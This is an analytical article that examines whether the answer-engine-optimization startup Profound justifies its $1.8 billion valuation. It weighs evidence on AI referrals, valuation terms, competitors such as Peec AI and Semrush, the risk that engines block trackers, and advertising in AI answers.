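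On days when the shoppers opened any product page at the store, 44 percent viewed a product from their own answer. The match fell to 1.5 percent when the researchers substituted a similar answer that somebody else had received, so the shoppers weren't just looking at the store's bestsellers.

These comparisons make it likely that AI recommendations bring visitors, but they don't prove it. A shopper might ask ChatGPT for a suitcase with good wheels because a friend had praised Halden's, then see Halden in the answer and search for it. The friend would deserve much of the credit for that search. Iannelli and Ai didn't observe purchases in either study and withheld the size of the panel. They work for Scrunch AI, which sells AI visibility tools.

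### The gains reported for Profound's customers

The sevenfold increase Sequoia Capital cites for Ramp, a financial software company, is in mentions rather than visits or customers. The figure comes from a case study by Profound, which reports that Ramp's visibility in answers about software for paying suppliers' bills rose from 3.2 to 22.2 percent "within a month". Ramp had published pages written for answer engines. Profound gives no comparison, such as Ramp's visibility for a product whose pages it hadn't changed.

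The dates in the case study are also unclear. Next to the final score of 22.2 percent, Profound shows the dates 1 December 2024 and 15 February 2025 and an unexplained figure of 12.2 percent. That figure could be the earlier score or the increase in percentage points, but either way Ramp's visibility only about doubled between those dates. It may have fallen before the month in which it rose sevenfold.

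In August 2025, Profound said that content made with its software had led to "a 700 percent increase in AI referrals in some cases". That is an eightfold rise in visits, but Profound didn't name the customers or give the starting numbers, the period or a comparison group. "In some cases" also suggests that these were the best results.

In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) found that AI referrals to their company's website, Glasp, grew 3.5-fold between January and May 2026 even for pages that nobody had optimized. If referrals to Profound's unnamed customers would have grown 3.5-fold anyway, the content would explain only a 2.3-fold rise. Growth figures also depend on the dates chosen. Glasp's daily ChatGPT traffic rose 38-fold between its lowest day in January and its highest in May.

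A large percentage rise in AI referrals can also bring few extra customers. Suppose Tessary's website gets 100,000 visits a month, of which 200, or 0.2 percent, are AI referrals. If AI referrals rise sevenfold, they reach 1,400, or about 1.4 percent of visits. If 2 percent of ordinary visitors buy and AI visitors are 72 percent likelier to do so, the 1,200 extra visits produce about 41 sales, compared with roughly 2,000 sales before the rise. If each extra referral is also accompanied by four visits that Tessary can't trace, and those visitors buy at the ordinary rate, the total is about 137 extra sales, an increase of 7 percent. That would be worth having, but most of it would come from the untraced visits.

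In June 2025, Kleiner Perkins wrote that answer engines brought some Profound customers 15 percent of their "referral traffic". The term normally means visits through links on other websites, excluding search, advertising and direct visits. Referrals made up about 6 percent of visits to the shops in Kaiser and Schulze's study, so 15 percent of referrals there would be roughly 0.9 percent of all visits.

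Other case studies show that mentions, visits and sales can be only weakly connected. CRS Credit API, which Profound names as a customer, increased its visibility 20-fold, but its weekly traffic from AI citations rose only 8 percent. Its visibility may have started near zero, or the new mentions may have come in answers to questions that few people ask. At Plaid, a financial data company, AI referrals rose by more than 300 percent and conversions from them by 210 percent, according to Profound. The share of these visits that led to conversions therefore fell by more than a fifth. Plaid still gained customers from AI links, but AI was already its fastest-growing source of visits before it hired Profound.

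Surveys can identify buyers who never clicked a link in an AI answer. Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, surveys visitors on its homepage. Profound reports that 40 percent of those surveyed said they had found the company through ChatGPT or another AI system. The survey can include people who later typed Zapier's name into Google, but it can't show whether they would have found Zapier anyway. People who use automation software also probably use AI more than most luggage buyers do.

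### An experiment that could measure extra sales

None of the studies in Martinez's review established a lasting effect on sales across engines. In November 2026, Iannelli and Ai still listed a randomized test as future work.

A large retailer could test this with a randomized experiment. It would pair products with similar past sales, then randomly choose one product in each pair and optimize its pages. After three months, it would compare the two groups' total sales across all channels, because counting only AI referrals would miss most of the buyers that AI answers bring.

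The test would need many products. If a typical product's sales vary from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 30 percent, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n products each is 30 × √(2/n) percentage points. With 100 products in each group, the margin of error is about ±8 points, too wide to detect even Tessary's hypothetical 7 percent gain. With 1,000, it is about ±2.6 points. Few brands sell 2,000 products, but Profound could combine results from many customers.

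Products from the same company also compete with each other. If 50 shoppers choose an optimized Tessary suitcase instead of an unoptimized one, the optimized group gains 50 sales and the unoptimized group loses 50. The test would show a difference of 100, even though the company sold no more suitcases. Randomizing whole categories, such as suitcases and umbrellas, would avoid most of this problem.

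Even a clear rise in sales might not come from AI answers, since a better product page can also persuade people who arrive from Google. To isolate the effect of a mention, Iannelli and Ai propose that an AI assistant choose at random which of several suitable products to name. Researchers could then compare each product's orders with and without the mention. The company that runs the assistant could easily run this experiment, but a brand can't because it doesn't control which products the assistant names.

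## What has to be true for Profound to be worth $1.8 billion

For Profound to be worth $1.8 billion, AI answers have to bring in enough buyers to justify the cost of tracking them. Even then, Profound could be worth far less if it can't keep charging large companies high prices while cheaper trackers, marketing software makers and the companies behind the answer engines offer parts of the same service.

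### What the price means

If the September and February valuations are both post-money, investors bought a tenth of Profound for $180 million, and existing shares had gained up to 62 percent since February. The gain would be smaller if Profound had issued new shares to employees between the two rounds.

If the $1.8 billion excludes the new cash, investors got only 9.1 percent of Profound for their $180 million, and the older shares have gained up to 80 percent since February. If only February's figure excludes the new cash, Profound was worth $1.096 billion after that round, and the shares have gained at most 48 percent since. No published account settles whether each valuation includes the cash raised. Everything PR News gives $1.8 billion as the valuation "after" the Series D, which suggests that it does, but Profound's February statement that it had reached "$1 billion in valuation" could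 mean either.

A few funds that already owned part of Profound agreed on the $1.8 billion valuation with the company in private, so it is not a market price. On a stock exchange, many people set a share's price by trading it every day, including people who sell because they think it costs too much. An outsider who thought Profound's valuation was too high had no way to bet against it, and an employee who wants to sell shares may not find a buyer.

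Startup investors also usually receive preferred shares, which let them take their money back in a sale before founders and employees get anything. Profound hasn't published its terms, but suppose its September investors have this right. If another company bought Profound for $900 million, half the September valuation, they could take back their $180 million instead of a tenth of the proceeds, or $90 million. Employees' shares lack this protection and are worth less, but the $1.8 billion valuation is the price of a protected share multiplied by the total number of shares. If all five rounds came with the same right, investors would have first claim on $334.5 million of any sale.

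### Working backwards to revenue

Profound has not published its revenue. GetLatka's *Profound revenue, valuation & funding* (2026) gives $6.8 million for 2025, but this estimate deserves little weight. The page credits it to Fortune, yet Lazarus's Fortune article on the February round contains no revenue figure. In October the page still listed only one Profound funding round, and it dates the founding of Scrunch, another AI visibility company, to 2012 instead of 2023.

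The valuation can at least show what different levels of revenue would imply.

| Yearly revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Revenue per customer, with 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| $18 million | 100 | $18,000 |
| $50 million | 36 | $50,000 |
| $100 million | 18 | $100,000 |
| $420 million | 4.3 | $420,000 |

Profound's prices give a rough idea of its revenue. Everything-PR's *Peec AI Profile* (2026) says that Profound dropped its self-serve plans for brands in mid-September and now quotes each brand a price after a free seven-day trial. Reviewers put that price at roughly $1,500 to $5,000 or more a month, a range Profound hasn't confirmed. A thousand customers paying those amounts would bring in $18 million to $60 million a year.

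Semrush, an established maker of SEO software, sells a platform for large companies. At the end of 2025 that platform had 579 customers and $37 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. ARR per customer was about $64,000. If Profound earned the same from each of 1,000 customers, its ARR would be $64 million, and its $1.8 billion valuation would be 28 times that.

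Revenue of $100 million is possible if Profound's biggest customers pay several times the reported prices, but its average customer would have to pay over 50 percent more than Semrush's. Reaching that revenue would be even harder if several of Profound's "enterprise brands" share one parent company's contract.

### What investors and buyers paid for similar companies

The closest comparison is Peec AI, the Berlin tracker that publishes its prices. *Peec AI doubles its valuation to $200M on GEO bet* (Dina, 2026) reported in late June that Peec was in talks to raise about $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $200 million. Its ARR had passed $10 million the month before. According to The Next Web's *Berlin’s Peec AI more than doubled revenue to $10M ARR*, TechCrunch checked that figure against the company's internal dashboard, so it is much more reliable than any estimate for Profound.

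The price was therefore about 20 times revenue. Asplund's *Peec vs. Profound* includes the new cash and uses a June ARR estimate of $11.5 million, which gives a multiple of 18. At those multiples, Profound would need $90 million to $100 million in revenue to justify its own $1.8 billion valuation.

Peec's multiple may already be out of date. Sacra's *Peec* estimates that ARR reached $20 million by the end of October, and a $210 million valuation would be only about 10 times that ARR. As of mid-November, Everything-PR had not confirmed that the round had closed.

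AirOps, which sells software for writing and updating content for AI search, raised $40 million at a $225 million valuation in November 2025 (Schwartz, 2025, *AirOps raises $40 million Series B at $225 million valuation*). Asplund estimates AirOps's annual recurring revenue for 2025 and gives figures for Similarweb, a publicly traded web analytics company.

| Company | Price | Yearly revenue | Price divided by revenue | Who set the price |
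|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peec AI | $210 million | $11.5 million (estimate) | 18 | Investors, in talks |
| AirOps | $225 million | $13 million (estimate) | 17 | Investors, in a private round |
| Semrush | $1.9 billion | $444 million | 4.3 | Adobe, buying the whole company |
| Similarweb | $650 million | $250 million | 2.6 | The stock market |

Growth explains most of the difference. Peec's ARR more than doubled in the first half of 2026, and AirOps's grew fivefold in 2025. Semrush's revenue grew 18 percent in 2025, and Similarweb's grew 13 percent in 2024. If a company's revenue doubles every year, a price of 36 times this year's revenue is 9 times revenue two years later. Profound's reported customer count rose 43 percent in less than seven months, but its revenue could have risen faster if existing customers bought more.

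Fast growth eventually slows, and the revenue multiple usually falls with it. Suppose Profound has $60 million in revenue now and buyers in five years will pay 4.3 times revenue, as Adobe did for Semrush. Profound would then need $420 million in revenue to be worth $1.8 billion, which means growing 48 percent a year. For the September investors to triple their money, it would need about $1.26 billion, or growth of 84 percent a year, even if it issued no more shares. Semrush took more than 17 years to reach $444 million.

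Semrush's sale also shows how much an acquirer's valuation of a company can differ from the stock market's. Bloomberg's *Adobe to Buy Marketing Platform Semrush in $1.9 Billion Deal* (2025) reports that Semrush's shares rose as much as 75 percent, to $11.83, after Adobe offered $12 each. They must have been trading at about $6.76 before the news. Adobe therefore paid 78 percent more than the market price, presumably because it expected to sell Semrush's tools to its own customers.

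A buyer might value Profound in the same way, but few companies could afford it. Bloomberg calls the Semrush purchase Adobe's third-largest ever, and Adobe now has less reason to buy a second company of this kind. On 3 June 2026, Sitecore (2026), which makes software for running websites, announced that it had acquired Scrunch. Sitecore did not disclose the price, but TechTarget's *Sitecore acquires Scrunch for answer engine optimization* cites a Bloomberg report of about $225 million, an eighth of Profound's valuation. Without a reliable revenue figure for Scrunch, we can't calculate what multiple of revenue Sitecore paid.

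### Cheaper trackers

A company that only wants to know how often AI answers mention it can pay far less than Profound's reported prices.

| Product | Reported monthly price |
|---|---|
| Otterly.AI | From $29 |
| HubSpot's AEO tool | $50, or free with its Marketing Hub Pro software |
| Peec AI | $95 to $495 |
| Profound | $1,500 to $5,000 or more (reviewers' estimate) |

Tessary, the invented luggage maker, tracks 200 visibility prompts. Peec's $495-a-month plan covers 350 prompts a day on three engines, so Tessary could track all its prompts for $5,940 a year, though on one fewer engine than before. If the reviewers are right, Profound would charge three to ten times as much. For the extra money, Tessary would get software that can also write and publish pages, from a vendor with the security certifications many large companies require.

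Prices have not collapsed so far. According to Sacra, Peec's average revenue per customer rose from about $2,000 a year in mid-2025 to $4,000 in May 2026, as larger companies and marketing agencies signed up. Its cheapest plan went from $89 to $95 a month. But $4,000 is a small fraction of what Profound needs from each customer. Sacra also expects pressure on prices if tracking becomes a routine task of submitting fixed prompts and counting brand names.

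Trackers also have higher costs than most software companies, which makes a high multiple of revenue harder to justify. Asplund points out that Semrush built its business by copying Google's results at almost no cost, while Peec pays to run each prompt every day. Profound also submits its customers' prompts daily. To use invented figures, if a tracker keeps 60 cents of each dollar after such costs and an ordinary software company keeps 80, $100 million of the tracker's revenue is worth no more than $75 million of the other company's.

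Several other companies compete with Profound for large customers. Everything-PR's *Evertune AI Brand Index* (2026) profiles Evertune, whose founders came from the advertising technology firm The Trade Desk. Evertune has raised $19 million and measures brands on 11 AI models. Bluefish, which has raised $68 million, says it serves a tenth of the Fortune 500, the same share that Profound reported in February. Brandlight, which has raised about $36 million, and Profound both name Estée Lauder as a customer. A large company that buys from both may be comparing them before choosing one.

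Profound has raised $334.5 million, more than Evertune, Peec, Brandlight, Bluefish and AirOps combined. Their total is about $270 million if Asplund's figure of $118 million for AirOps is right. The money lets Profound hire more engineers and salespeople and survive a price war for longer, but it doesn't give customers a reason to pay more for the same count of mentions.

Better data might set Profound apart. *AEO Will Be Won With Solutions That Provide Intelligence, Orchestration, And Outcomes*, by the independent research firm Forrester, says most AEO tools license the same synthetic datasets. Forrester expects vendors to distinguish themselves in the near term through records of what people really ask. Profound has such records, but it licenses them from consumer panels run by other firms. Unless those contracts are exclusive, a competitor could buy the same data.

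### Tracking as part of a larger product

Companies that already sell marketing software can offer AI tracking as one more feature. Adobe completed its purchase of Semrush on 28 April 2026 and is combining it with its own AI visibility tool, LLM Optimizer, and with its software for running websites, which many large companies use. HubSpot added tracking by buying the startup XFunnel. Ahrefs, another SEO company, offers data on more than 400 million prompts.

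Sacra judges that neither Semrush nor Ahrefs matches Peec's detail on individual prompts and cited pages. They may not need to, because a marketing director who already pays for Semrush can add AI tracking to the contract without finding a new budget or putting another supplier through a security review.

Semrush's accounts are good evidence that an SEO company can sell AI features on a larger scale than a specialist. ARR from its AI products rose from $4 million to $38 million during 2025, an increase almost seven times the total year-end ARR of Peec, the best-documented specialist. Some of the increase may have come from AI writing tools or from customers who moved over from older products.

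A company that uses a tracker built into its website software may lose its tracking history if it later changes that software. Sitecore's marketing chief told TechTarget that existing customers could keep using Scrunch separately, though its features would eventually become part of Sitecore. Brands that use marketing software from several companies may prefer a tracker that works with all of it.

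### Whether agents keep customers from leaving

Profound's best defense against cheaper trackers is that software that does a customer's daily work is harder to replace than a dashboard, which a customer can replace in an afternoon. If Tessary has set up Agents that draft letters to magazines, correct its product pages and publish through its website system, it would have to rebuild and test all of them to switch. Sacra argued in a 2025 profile of Profound that customers would face high switching costs once they built its data into their plans and reports.

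Profound's claim that over 500 customers used Agents every day in February supports this, though the earlier doubt about how many people read the results still applies. Renewal rates would be better evidence, but Profound hasn't published them. Net revenue retention would also be useful. It compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago. If 100 customers paid $5 million last year, and the 90 who remain pay $6 million this year, retention is 120 percent and revenue grows without any new customers.

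Sacra says Peec has strong retention among agencies, which make up about half its customers. Agencies often begin by tracking two or three clients and later track 25 or more. That growth comes from measurement alone, so agents aren't the only way to get customers to spend more.

The market for agents is also crowded. AirOps started with content production, according to Everything-PR (*AirOps*, 2026), and AthenaHQ and Bluefish sell software that acts on its own findings. Asplund expects all these companies to end up selling the same kind of product, which measures visibility and does the work to improve it.

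General-purpose AI systems may be stronger competition. Peec already lets Claude and the coding tool Cursor query its data in ordinary language. Tessary could buy the $495 plan, ask Claude to find the most cited suitcase reviews, and have it draft the letters. Profound's Agents would have to be noticeably better at marketing than models anyone can rent to keep that work. That is presumably why Profound wants to train its own models.

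Profound could charge much more if it could show that its work increased sales. Forrester found that no AEO product can yet determine with certainty how a higher citation rate affected sales, and it expects the first one that can to outperform the others. A company might pay $60,000 out of curiosity about AI answers, but it would probably want evidence of extra customers before paying $420,000.

### What happens if an engine cuts off access

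Profound's measurements depend on submitting prompts to other companies' products thousands of times a day. Google forbids automated searches without its permission. OpenAI's terms of use for ChatGPT, as of December 2024, also barred people from extracting its output automatically. The trackers still deliver daily results, so these companies have evidently not enforced such rules strictly, but Profound would be safer with contracts that permit its automated prompts.

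Engines sell automated access through developer interfaces, but the answers can differ from what ordinary users get, as the audit of AI product recommendations found for ChatGPT. Peec therefore uses browser automation, in which a program operates the public website as a person would. Sacra notes that Peec's engineers have to repair the program whenever an engine changes its pages. An engine could make this automation much harder by requiring an account for every question or limiting how many questions each account can ask.

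Suppose the engine that names Tessary most often blocked all trackers. Tessary appears in 12 percent of that engine's answers and 4 percent of answers from each of the other three, so its overall rate is 6 percent. Without the blocked engine, the measured rate would drop to 4 percent, even though the answers shoppers receive hadn't changed. The marketing team would lose a quarter of its data and the ability to compare this year with last year. If the blocked engine were ChatGPT, data from the other three might not be worth the subscription.

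If blocked, Profound could pay for the developer interface and accept answers that match the public ones less closely. It could also draw more on its consumer panels, which record real use. But panel members rarely type the exact prompts a customer wants to follow, and never 30 times a month. Agent Analytics would keep working, because it uses records from the customer's own website. Sacra's profile of Profound warned that a block by any major engine would require costly workarounds and materially reduce the value of the service.

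A block would hurt Peec and Semrush too, so Profound wouldn't necessarily lose customers to them. But Adobe has other products to sell while its engineers look for a solution.

An AI company might instead sell trackers an official feed of its engine's answers. That would remove the legal and technical risk but make the business easier to enter, because any startup that could afford the feed would have the same measurements as Profound. The AI company could also raise the price each year.

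### When the engines offer their own data

The company that runs an answer engine has better data about it than any tracker can collect. OpenAI can count how many people asked about carry-on suitcases last month and how often the answers named Tessary. Profound has to estimate the number of people from a panel and the rate of mentions from daily samples. If OpenAI gave brands those figures for free, much of Profound's original product would lose its value.

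Google already offers some analytics in free reports, which count links but not mentions. Forrester expects answer engines to launch their own analytics tools but argues that vendors with extensive data that nobody else has will remain essential.

Profound can reply that brands want one neutral measure across all engines. OpenAI's figures would cover only ChatGPT, and a company that sells advertising has an interest in how its results look. Semrush's history supports this reply. Google has long given website owners free reports on their search performance, but Semrush still built a business with $444 million in revenue, partly because its customers could also see how their competitors ranked. OpenAI, like Google, would probably be reluctant to show Tessary how Halden is doing.

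The low overlap between engines' sources also favours a tool that covers them all. The evidence on brand names is weaker, since *Ask Again* found that different engines' lists had similarity scores of about one half. A small company might reasonably check one engine and assume the others are similar. Neutrality doesn't favour Profound over Peec or Evertune, which cover just as many engines.

### Advertising in AI answers

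Advertising could shrink Profound's business or greatly enlarge it. Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (April 2026) described the advertising market in chatbots as "still nascent", which left brands dependent on being mentioned for free. Once brands can buy a place in an answer, some will spend less on trying to earn one, because an ad can appear the next day, while a better size guide may never change an answer.

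But ads don't make free mentions worthless, just as search advertising didn't end SEO. Brands that advertise still need to know where they get mentioned for free, so Profound can sell that information alongside Ads Studio, its tool for managing ads in ChatGPT.

Asplund considers advertising the best hope for the whole industry, because companies like Peec could then compete for advertising budgets as well as the smaller budgets for SEO tools. Two examples of companies that help others buy or sell advertising are AppLovin, worth $152 billion, and The Trade Desk, worth $9 billion. The gap between them shows that the size of a market is a poor guide to the value of one firm in it.

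Profound would need a great deal of advertising to pass through its software. It took no share of the ad spending in its summer test. If it later charged 5 percent, it would have to manage $1 billion of ads a year to add $50 million in annual revenue. That would take 2,500 brands each spending $100,000 a quarter, the target in the test, which is two and a half times as many customers as Profound reported in September.

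Ads Studio would also make Profound more dependent on OpenAI, which decides who can place ads in ChatGPT and could offer a free tool for placing them. A fee based on ad spending would create a conflict of interest. When Tessary's visibility fell, Profound could recommend better pages or more ads, and it would earn a commission only on the ads.
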